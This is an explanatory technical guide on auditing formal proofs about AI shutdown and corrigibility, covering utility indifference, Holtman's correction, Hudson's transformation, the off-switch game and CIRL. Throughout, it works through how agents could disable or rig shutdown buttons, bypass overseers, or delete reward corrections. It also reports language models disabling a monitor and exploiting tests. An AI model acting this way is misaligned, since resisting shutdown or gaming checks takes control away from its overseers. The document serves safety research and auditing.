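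That label is honest but too brief to support a decision about shutdown, because it doesn't specify whether an AI agent compared every definition with the written mathematics or only confirmed that the files compiled. For a shutdown theorem, the record should name who read each definition, the plain-English requirement they compared it with, and the good and bad agents they tested it on.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the proposition encoded in Lean from the theorem in the manuscript and from the achievement claimed in the announcement. A label like "machine-checked" can blur the three, but Lean's check covers only the encoded proposition. They examined 18 assessments of the ten results, including at least one assessment of their own, and found no confirmed substantive error in a main result, although some assessments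 left steps unchecked.

In one assessment, the reviewer had to withdraw an objection to a formula because automatic conversion from PDF had dropped a bar over a letter. The bar marked a probability of failure, so without it the reviewer read a probability of success. The same error in a shutdown theorem could turn "not pressed" into "pressed", so reviewers should read the Lean source and not a converted copy.

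The name of a famous problem may refer to more than one statement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Most people use "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean the version without an outside force, which this proof does not address. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Independent review was still incomplete in late September, and the remaining work included confirming that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

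### What "shutdownable" means

The same difficulty arises with "shutdownable." Soares and colleagues give five desiderata about the reasons a utility function gives an agent, and these extend to any agents that the agent builds. Thornley instead sets requirements for behavior: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

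Thorstad changes Thornley's version in three ways. He replaces the button press with any request to shut down. He limits the requirements to stated circumstances, which in his main version are those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent that is about to do great harm perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Operators could reasonably keep or drop that ban. A power company might want its control system to call for a shutdown when something is wrong, while a company with thousands of office assistants might not want them to keep asking to be shut down.

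The table shows how five otherwise competent agents fare under these definitions. In the last column, Thorstad's requirements apply in all circumstances except where noted.

| Agent | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks its operators to stop it when it is about to cause harm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Obeys its button but writes software that nobody can stop | Fails | Passes | Passes |
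| Obeys its button but ignores a spoken request to stop | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Cuts the button's cable by accident, so a later press has no effect | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Accepts shutdown only when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe | Fails | Fails | Passes only the catastrophe version |

The agent with the severed cable passes the first definition because it had no reason to disable the button and would still have reason to stop if it learned of a press. It fails the other two because it does not stop. None of the three definitions implies another, so a proof that an agent is "shutdownable" in one sense may not show that it is shutdownable in the others. The reviewer has to decide which of these agents would be unacceptable and then check that the theorem excludes them.

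Even with an agreed definition, a proof's relevance depends on which events its model includes. Thornley proves that an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about how it treated the button. Thorstad adds an earlier event, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request might persuade the agent that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also probably distinguish between honoring the request and defying it, even if everything afterwards were the same. That would violate Thornley's assumption, so the proof, though valid, wouldn't apply to such an agent. Whether developers can build one is a separate dispute, and Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button.

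## Auditing an indifference proof

Utility indifference compensates the agent for whatever it loses when someone presses its shutdown button. The aim is to make tampering with the button pointless, so the agent does not need to dislike tampering. The indifference theorem is short and usually true, so the auditor's time is better spent on how the design calculates the compensation and on what the agent could still gain by interfering with the button.

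### The compensation term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person with a finger on a detonator. Because the AI could take control of the detonator, Armstrong imagines an indifferent AI instead.

A designer could try to produce indifference by fixing the reward for stopping in advance, but Holtman's car factory example shows how exact that reward would have to be. If each electric car earns the agent 1.5 after the button press, the agent lobbies to delay the press, and if each earns 2.5, it lobbies to hasten it. Of the seven values Holtman tried, only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. Letting people choose the reward when they press the button doesn't help, because the agent can then lobby over the reward. Holtman credits a later paper by Armstrong with the solution of having the agent itself calculate the balancing amount when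 the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues study such a calculation in a model with two steps. The agent takes an action a, someone presses the button or nobody does, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent's utility is U_N, its normal goal. If someone presses, its utility is U_S, a function that rewards shutting down, plus a compensation term f. To make the two cases equal on average, f has to satisfy

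E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a]

where E[U_N | not pressed; a] means the average of U_N over the cases in which the agent takes action a and nobody presses. Rearranging gives

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Suppose that continuing is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2. The compensation is then 8. If the chance of a press is p, the agent expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (2 + 8) = 10

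whatever p is. Blocking the button at a cost of 1 would leave it with 9, so it has no reason to do so.

The same cancellation works for any numbers. The expected utility of an action a always equals E[U_N | not pressed; a], and the probability of a press drops out. This is the whole indifference theorem, and a proof assistant could check it in a few lines. It also means that the agent ranks its actions only by how well they turn out in the cases where nobody presses.

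### A true theorem and a broken button

Suppose the agent can also reroute a power cable, which would raise the value of its work from 10 to 10.1 but disconnect the button. The corrected agent reroutes the cable. The theorem remains true, because the agent gains nothing from the lower chance of a press. It would also reroute the cable for the extra 0.1 if the button were unaffected. Any benefit other than avoiding a press, however small, is enough to make the agent disable the button.

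Holtman reproduced this in simulation, with actions that press or disable the button and can also slightly change how many cars the factory makes in that step. When these actions lowered output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When they didn't change output, leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it were equally good. When they raised output by 1%, the agent always pressed or disabled the button.

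Holtman's remedy is to make tampering require a lot of resources. In one suggested arrangement, a program inside the agent's computing core checks for regular permission messages from a remote center, each signed with a secret key. People stop the agent by telling the center to stop sending them. The agent could defeat this only by cracking the encryption or attacking the center, and both would take resources that it could use to make cars. This is sensible engineering, but it depends on the hardware. A formal statement should therefore include it as an explicit assumption, such as "every action that disables the button loses more than it gains", so that someone can check it against the real machine.

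The same arithmetic explains why the agent won't maintain its button. If rust is about to break the button and a repair would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent expects 9.9 with the repair and 10 without it, so it lets the button fail. Arbital's explanatory article *Utility indifference* defines a more ambitious goal, in which the AI has no wish to cause or prevent a press and also wants to preserve the button, even if it can modify itself. A submission may also call the weaker property "utility indifference", so the auditor should look for a clause about preserving the button in the formal statement.

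### Three meanings of "not pressed"

There is more than one way to define the utility the agent would have had if nobody had pressed the shutdown button, and the choice of definition can determine whether the agent tries to get the button pressed.

An agent is about to dig in ground that is equally likely to contain ore or nothing. The ore is worth 10 to the agent if nobody stops it. The agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button only if the ground is empty. Nobody else will press the button, so without the arm the agent expects 5. Shutdown is again worth 2, but the compensation subtracts this amount, so it cancels out.

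| What the compensation restores | Agent's total after a press | Expected value with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The average over cases where nobody pressed | 10 | (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 |
| The average over both worlds, with something holding the button unpressed | 5 | (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 |
| What the actual world would have yielded without the press | 0 | (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 |

The correction term studied by Soares and colleagues averages over cases where nobody pressed the button, which treats an unpressed button as evidence. Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only where there is ore, so the average is 10. The agent has managed the news by arranging for an unpressed button to mean that there was ore, and the correction then credits it with utility as if there had been ore. It would give up almost 5 units of utility to build the arm.

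If an outside intervention holds the button unpressed, the arm no longer affects which cases enter the average. This removes the evidence, and the compensation falls to 5. The agent still profits from the arm, because presses happen only in the empty world, where it gives up 0 and receives 5. The profit disappears only when the compensation depends on the actual world. Empty ground would have yielded 0 without the press, so the agent receives 0 and gains nothing from the arm.

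A reviewer who writes the trusted statement can better formalize indifference by comparing the same world with and without a press. The requirement "The agent's expected utility given a press equals its expected utility given no press" sounds fair but can mislead. With the arm in place, the only design in the table that satisfies it is the one that raises the agent's value to 10. The design with no motive to build the arm fails, since its agent expects 0 given a press and 10 given none.

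Holtman simulated a gamble of this kind, described by Soares and colleagues. The agent normally builds 10 cars in a step. If it gambles and wins, it gets 20 cars. If it loses, it gets none and an arm presses the button. With the correction of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled at every chance of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30%. With Holtman's own correction, which depends on the actual state of the world, it refused at 40% and below, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled above that, which maximizes the expected number of cars. However, the agent didn't have to give up any car production to get the arm, so even with Holtman's correction it could cause its own button to be pressed by gambling when the chance of winning was above 50%.

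A design can also apply the intervention to the agent's whole decision. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* builds an AI from two subagents, each with a veto. One pursues the normal goal as though the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, and the other pursues the shutdown goal as though the button will be pressed whatever anyone does. Neither subagent's calculation includes anything that causes a press, so the arm changes nothing for either of them. In the digging example, the subagent with the normal goal expects 5 with or without the arm. The figure of 7.5 comes from a design where the intervention affects only the compensation and the agent still plans around real presses. An auditor who finds an intervention in the definitions therefore has to check whether it applies to the whole decision or only to the compensation.

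This proposal has its own drawbacks. One reader pointed out that the AI would bet heavily that the button's state is unrelated to whether a person presses it, so a better-informed agent could win money from the AI. The post also concedes that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill the operators.

### Events that the agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. Their example is a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 for a wrong decision about a wristband, but only if a human check catches the error. Because that happens only one time in a hundred, the robot gives everyone a wristband.

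One fix is to replace the condition "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have one if the robot had checked everybody's ID". The robot cannot influence whether the new condition is true, so it stops rigging. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method is not useful where people want the event to give them actual control. Such a shutdown design would respond to whether someone would have pressed the button under some default behavior, so it could ignore a person who is pressing it now.

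Their alternative replaces the real event with substitute events that the agent cannot influence. In the concert example, these are the random human checks, and the drinks reward counts only when a person has checked the customer's ID. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent follows the shutdown goal once a press is certain whatever it does, and the normal goal once a press is impossible whatever it does. The theorem does not cover other cases, and it applies only if suitable substitute events exist. A submission that cites it should name those events for the actual button.

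Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the compensation must be calculated from the agent's own estimates, even where they are wrong. Suppose the designers value continuing at 10 and shutdown at 2, so they set the compensation at 8. If the agent agrees about shutdown but expects 12 from continuing, a press leaves it with 10 by its own estimate. An agent that expects a press will then give up as much as 2 to prevent it. A theorem that uses one probability distribution for both the designers and the agent excludes this problem by assumption.

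A different failure occurs when the agent is sure that a press is coming. There are then no cases in which nobody presses, so the average over them is zero divided by zero. Holtman's simulated agent often predicted a press with certainty. The simulator arbitrarily set the undefined average to 0, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. Lean's mathematical library also defines division by zero as zero, so a formal definition can compile and produce the same result. In the first example, the compensation would become 0 − 2 = −2, a certain press would be worth 0, and blocking it would be worth 9 after the penalty of 1. A carefully stated theorem assumes that a press is neither certain nor impossible, but an operator can make that assumption false by announcing a shutdown in advance.

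### Indifference and sensible bets

No choice of compensation avoids every cost. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* concerns two conditions, both stated in terms of the agent's normal goal:

- Weak indifference: if action A has higher expected utility than B given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers A. An agent that violates this would give up utility just to change the chance of a press.
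- Sane pure bets: if A and B lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having cyclic preferences, though both sound modest. The original proof involves a war, a courier and bets on who will win. A reader suggested recasting it in terms of shutdown, which works with the same numbers. The agent can behave alarmingly, which makes the shutdown button 90% likely to be pressed, or reassuringly, which makes it 10% likely. The agent also bets 1 unit on whether the button will be pressed, and pays a fee of 0.1 if it bets on the outcome that its behavior makes likely.

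| Behavior and bet | Utility if nobody presses | Utility if someone presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, bets on no press | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, bets on a press | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the agent behaves alarmingly and bets on no press, sane pure bets requires it to bet on a press instead, since 0.8 is better than 0.1. Weak indifference then requires it to behave reassuringly and keep the same bet, which saves the fee whether or not anyone presses. But a press is now unlikely, so sane pure bets requires it to bet on no press. Weak indifference then favors alarming behavior with that bet, which saves the fee again and returns the agent to its original choice. A similar problem exists for any utility function that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

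The corrected agent of Soares and colleagues escapes the circle by considering only cases where nobody presses the button, which makes it bet badly. It behaves alarmingly and bets on no press because it values that choice at 1.0, although the true expected utility is 0.1. In the post's more extreme case, such an agent accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does, however likely a press is.

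This result gives an auditor a quick test. If an AI system claims to have proved that its agent satisfies both conditions in every decision problem and never has circular preferences, then the proof's assumptions contradict each other or its definitions differ from the ones used here. The auditor can put the four options into the formal model and see which step fails. A sound theorem drops one condition and ideally limits how much utility the agent can lose as a result.

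It is unclear whether operators should want sane pure bets. The same reader imagined an AI tasked with improving human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence quickly but also makes people love the AI too much to shut it down. If the chance of a press is close to zero either way, the condition favors the virus. The condition compares only the chances of a press, so it can't distinguish between actions that have the same chance for very different reasons.

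### Holtman's correction

Holtman calculates the compensation from the state of the world at the moment of the press, which the formal model defines to include everything that has happened so far:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is that state, V_N(x) is what an agent with the normal goal could expect from then on, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent with the shutdown goal. After a press, the agent's total is V_S(x) + f(x), which equals V_N(x). With this correction, the simulated factory agent did not lobby, even when one act of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps.

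Holtman concludes that the complete design meets all six desiderata, but some have stronger support than others. Formal proofs cover the first and fifth, which say that the agent acts exactly like one with the shutdown goal after a button press and exactly like one with the normal goal before it. The claims that the agent will not prevent or cause a press rest on making those actions a net loss for the agent. A separate proof shows that the agent has an incentive to protect its shutdown goal from alteration, and the claim about other agents rests partly on an expectation of how advanced agents will behave. If an AI system cites this work as a proof of corrigibility, the auditor should check which of these claims the system's own formal statement contains.

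The first of the proofs' three assumptions is that the agent can preserve its reward function while acting optimally. Holtman simulated a violation of this assumption by adding a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor then lobbied to delay the stop button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the agent held out until the offer reached about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites and would let anyone extort cars by threatening to alter its reward function.

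The other two assumptions are that rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent carries, and that nothing in the physical world depends on it either. Holtman added the second only because the proof needed it, and dropping it exposed a loophole. The agent can build a device that reads its reward function and sabotages production if it finds the pure shutdown goal. The real agent never carries that goal alone, so the device never acts, but it lowers V_S(x), the calculated value of shutdown, which the compensation subtracts. In the earlier example, if the device cuts V_S(x) from 2 to 0 while real shutdown is still worth 2, the compensation rises from 8 to 10 and a press is now worth 12. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press.

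Holtman fixed this with a version that calculates both values without changing the reward function physically present in the agent. The episode is a good reason to examine every assumption in a proof, including the dull ones. For each, the auditor can ask whether the agent could make it false and would benefit from doing so.

Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent preserve the equipment it will need after a button press. In one simulation, a fault was going to disable the electric car line at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by building one car fewer. With only the basic correction, the agent would not give up the car. It did so when given an extra penalty that applies whenever an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer achieve a minimum score. This penalty does not protect the button, because breaking the button does not change the score that an agent already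 pursuing the shutdown goal could achieve.

The penalty also helps with sub-agents, but only where the shutdown goal counts what they make. The agent with the penalty built a second petrol car line that it could stop, while the agent without the penalty was indifferent to whether the line could be stopped. Neither would care about stopping a line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal penalizes only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer controllable sub-agents anyway, since the agents' own plans may change. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

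Finally, the correction makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, the agent knew exactly when the press was coming, yet it stopped work in the last step beforehand to build a faster petrol line that it never used. Operators may accept such waste to get an agent that doesn't try to influence whether the button is pressed, but they should know about it before they rely on the agent's investment decisions.

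### Hudson's transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different route. Instead of compensating the agent after a press, the design gives it a free way to refuse shutdown and then rewards it for not using it. The construction applies to changes of goal in general, with shutdown as one case:

1. Give the agent a choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing any shutdown request.
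2. Predict how much value each action would bring under the original goal if the agent refused.
3. Reward the agent with that predicted value as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses, and make it care only about this immediate reward.
4. Add a small bonus δ if the agent accepts.

For the toy agent that can cut its wire, the transformation changes the values as follows:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
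|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Cut the wire, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Cut the wire, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + δ |

The best choice is now to work and accept shutdown. Because the agent can refuse freely, cutting the wire would waste effort, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The agent receives the bonus for being willing to stop, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. The digging agent would gain nothing from its arm either, since the prediction assumes that it refuses the resulting request, and it expects 5 with or without the arm.

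Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, in the sense that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were sure to survive every request. Hudson also proves that the agent loses no performance before the first request. The original goal must not assign value to its own survival, and the performance result assumes, much as Holtman does, that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The agent must also receive its reward before the action takes effect, so that it cannot gain by tampering with the calculation.

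This theorem doesn't rule out rerouting the power cable either. Rerouting it is worth 10.1 + δ to the agent, and leaving it alone is worth 10 + δ. The agent would make the same choice if its goal were sure to survive, so rerouting satisfies Hudson's definition. Hudson notes that actions which prevent requests without losing the agent any value remain possible, so disrupting the channel must lose it at least a little value. Hudson also notes that an AI may block shutdown as an unintended side effect.

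The guarantee is also limited to shutdown requests made through designated channels, so the agent may still resist other ways of stopping it. In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crossing a grid could meet two kinds of shutdown tile, and the intended behavior was to accept shutdown from the designated tile and disable the other. An operator who relies on the main power switch as a last resort must make sure that it counts as a designated channel.

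Hudson trained agents in this grid from 64 random starting points. With both tiles active, 89% of the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown, about as many as possible given that the signal came only 90% of the time. Fewer than 10% of agents trained with other methods accepted it. Removing the option to refuse did not help, because 62.5% of the agents without that option resisted another way, by pressing the button that turned off the designated signal.

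Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by giving them instructions in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to do so. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when told that they could, and 1% of the time when told to pursue the transformed goal. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, which fits the theorem, since the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal. The models were only instructed to pursue the transformed goal, so the results are weaker evidence than if the models had that goal. Comparing the theorem's agent with a trained system requires other evidence, including work on how learning algorithms respond to interruptions.

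Hudson extends the transformation to cover successors. The agent can also refuse requests sent to agents it creates, and creating any agent that lacks the same property brings a penalty larger than any gain the agent could make. The extension assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests, for now, counting actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That definition might not cover hiring an outside company to build unstoppable software.

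### Questions for any indifference theorem

An auditor can ask the AI system that supplied the theorem the following questions, and should request the relevant line of the formal statement with each answer.

1. Exactly what does the compensation restore? Work through the digging example using the submitted definitions. A value above 5 means that the agent profits from arranging its own shutdown.
2. Whose estimates does the calculation use, and what happens when the agent is certain of a press? If the theorem excludes certainty, the operators need to know whether they may announce a shutdown.
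3. Would the agent break the button for a gain of 0.1, or spend 0.1 to repair it? If the model contains no such options, ask what justifies leaving them out of a model of the real machine.
4. Can the agent change any quantity that the compensation depends on? This includes the calculated value of shutdown, the agent's own reward function, and any device that could read it.
5. Which poor bets does the agent accept, and how much can it lose on them? "None" is a credible answer only if the theorem restricts the decisions that the agent can face or gives up weak indifference.
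6. What counts as creating another agent? Try a sub-agent that makes only one component, and a contractor who builds the software on the agent's behalf.
7. Which events count as a press? The answer should cover the ordinary button, a spoken request and the main power switch. Whether the agent's own model of the world can identify those events is a matter for the comparison with the deployed environment.

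## Auditing a deference proof

Unlike an indifferent agent, a deferential one prefers that a human make the choice. Every deference theorem therefore contains a model of a person, and may not apply if the real person is tired, badly informed or slow to reply. Much of the audit is working out how good the modeled human has to be for the theorem to hold.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a single decision. Suppose a garden robot is considering whether to fell an old tree. Felling it is worth +10 to the owner if she wants it gone and −5 if she is fond of it. She knows which is true, but the robot knows only that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The robot wants whatever is best for her, so its three moves have these values:

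- **Act.** Bypassing the owner and felling the tree is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.
- **Stop.** Switching itself off is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The owner allows the felling only if she wants the tree gone, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot waits. Its advantage over acting is 2, which is the expected harm that the owner prevents (0.4 × 5).

In the general proof, U is the value of the action. Acting is worth E[U], stopping is worth 0, and waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as acting or stopping. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it is 99% confident that the action is good.

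The argument requires the human's choice to depend on the action's value. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 2 and acting 4, so the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human presses the switch with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth, waiting is never better than both acting and switching itself off. An auditor can test for this dependence by replacing the modeled human with a coin toss. If the proof still works, the agent's deference doesn't depend on human judgment and has some other source, such as a move missing from the agent's options.

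### How many mistakes the human can make

Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e. She then allows a felling she wants with probability 1 − e and one she doesn't want with probability e:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 6 − 8e

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.25. Above that, it bypasses the owner for her own good. Bypassing the owner is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

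A single error rate hides an important difference between false alarms and missed harms. If the owner stops a felling she wants with probability f and allows one she doesn't want with probability m, waiting is worth 6 − 6f − 2m. It beats acting when

2 × (1 − m) > 6 × f

The left side is the harm the owner prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks. Waiting can be worse than acting only if she raises false alarms, because any harm she misses would also have happened if the robot had acted without waiting. Even if she catches every bad felling, the robot bypasses her once she stops more than a third of the good ones. Hitting the switch at the slightest doubt may therefore be less safe than it seems, because it gives this kind of agent a reason to disable the switch.

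People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a curve on which the human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). Here e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate, and a larger β means more random decisions. With β = 5, the owner allows 88% of good fellings and 27% of bad ones, so waiting is worth about 4.75 and the robot waits. With β = 10, the figures are 73% and 38%, waiting is worth about 3.63, and the robot acts. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

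Δ = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of the human's judgment. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how steeply approval rises with value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular curve. They describe the decision with five numbers:

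- p, the probability that the action is good
- G, its average value if it is good
- B, its average value if it is bad (a negative number)
- r₊, the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good
- r₋, the probability that the human decides correctly if it is bad

Their proof gives the value of waiting as p × r₊ × G + (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × B. For the garden robot this is again 6 − 8e. The formula helps an auditor because someone could try to estimate each number in it for a real operator.

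Wängberg and colleagues present their result as complete for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, but the formula needs another assumption. It multiplies the human's average accuracy by the action's average value, which is correct only if accuracy and value are unrelated among good actions and among bad ones. Suppose a felling the owner wants is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, so the average is still 10. She catches every bad felling and wrongly stops a fifth of the good ones. The formula gives waiting a value of 4.8, so the robot should wait. If all her mistakes concern fellings worth 1, waiting is actually worth 5.88. If they all concern fellings worth 19, it is worth only 3.72, and the robot bypasses her. All five numbers are the same in both cases. An average error rate is therefore not enough when operators make their worst mistakes in emergencies.

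### A robot that is nearly sure

After years with the same owner, the robot might assign a probability of only 0.01 to her being fond of a tree. Acting is then worth 9.85, and waiting for an owner who never errs is worth 9.9. The robot still waits, but it gains only 0.05, so it would act if delay reduced the value of waiting by 0.1. In the original case, it would have waited despite any reduction up to 2.

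The owner also has much less room for error, because the robot now bypasses her if she chooses wrongly more than about 0.5% of the time, compared with 25% before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting for the human is optimal only if she always decides correctly.

The original off-switch game doesn't penalize the agent for waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original game's main results need human feedback to be free. Real operators take time to read a request, and an agent that sends thousands a day will use up a lot of that time. The agent's confidence may also grow with experience, so a proof that covers its first day may not cover its behavior a year later.

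A designer could respond by keeping the robot artificially unsure. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, but the designer fixes the robot's beliefs at 0.6 and 0.4, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The robot estimates that waiting yields 5.2 and acting yields 4, so it waits. In fact, waiting yields about 8.9 and acting would yield 9.85, so the owner loses almost 1 unit per tree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off, which gets steeper as the robot has more actions to choose from. If a submission relies on the agent's uncertainty, the auditor should ask what maintains that uncertainty and how much useful work the agent gives up because of it.

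### Learning the answer another way

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the garden robot can disable its switch and read the owner's old letters to learn what she wants, which together lower its payoff by c. It then fells the tree only if she wants it gone, which is worth 6 − c. If she never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 6 and the letters are not worth reading. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.2, so the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less than 0.8. Reading the letters with the switch still connected would not solve the problem, because once the robot knows what she wants, it has nothing to learn from her and her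 occasional mistakes are a reason to bypass her.

The three-move proof doesn't cover a robot with this fourth move, so an auditor should look for moves the proof omits that would give the agent the human's information without letting the human veto its action. An office assistant with access to its operators' email has many such moves, and they become easier to make as the assistant gets better at predicting what people want.

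### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

So far the robot has had accurate beliefs, apart from the uncertainty its designer deliberately gave it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what that person values.

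In Carey's games, the human's interests depend on a parameter that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it expects that action to be worth at least 2. In 5% of all cases the human therefore loses 50, which lowers their average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

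Carey then tries several kinds of off switch:

| Change to the game | What happens |
|---|---|
| The robot may obey a shutdown order | The faulty robot ignores the order, because it expects to do better by continuing |
| Built-in code makes the robot obey | The human can stop faulty robots and gets 0.9 on average |
| The robot can also take a route where no shutdown order can reach it | The faulty robot takes that route, and the losses return |
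| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Robots without the fault shut down too, so the human gets nothing |
| The robot gets compensation for shutting down, as in utility indifference | The switch fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, as with the rerouted power cable |

This is consistent with the earlier theorems. As Carey explains, they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's values from its evidence. But people need a shutdown button precisely when other safeguards have failed, and they may be pressing it because the robot's beliefs are wrong. As with an indifference theorem, the auditor should check that the formal statement has separate symbols for the agent's beliefs and the true probabilities.

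Having the agent check its own model does not fully solve this. Carey discusses a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the agent obeys every order during a trial period and tests whether its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Suppose a programming error makes the agent treat two actions as one. The human keeps ordering the better action, and the agent records a correct prediction each time. When the trial ends, the agent always performs the worse one. If the better action was "shut down", the agent would pass its own test and then ignore every shutdown order.

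Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. This needs an agent that meets three requirements:

1. The module can override the agent's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

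These requirements must hold even when the agent's reward function, prior beliefs or list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not construct one. The auditor should also check what a submission means by "verified module". Verifying the module's code can help establish that it detects commands and sends the right signal. But the second and third requirements concern the incentives of the whole agent and need their own theorem, covering a stated range of errors.

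### When the agent knows more than the human

The owner in the tree example knows exactly what the felling is worth to her. Operators often know less, and an agent may have seen much that they haven't. Garber and colleagues study this situation with a human who always makes the best decision given what the human knows, and an agent that has exactly the same goal.

In their example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is for the legacy version or the modern one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

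| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The average value is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Since each version is equally likely, the overall average is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal strategy, and under it the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though neither makes a mistake and both want the same thing.

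Garber and colleagues also prove that deference is safe to expect when the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. In that case, there is an optimal strategy in which the assistant always asks, even if both are ignorant of other facts. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to ask.

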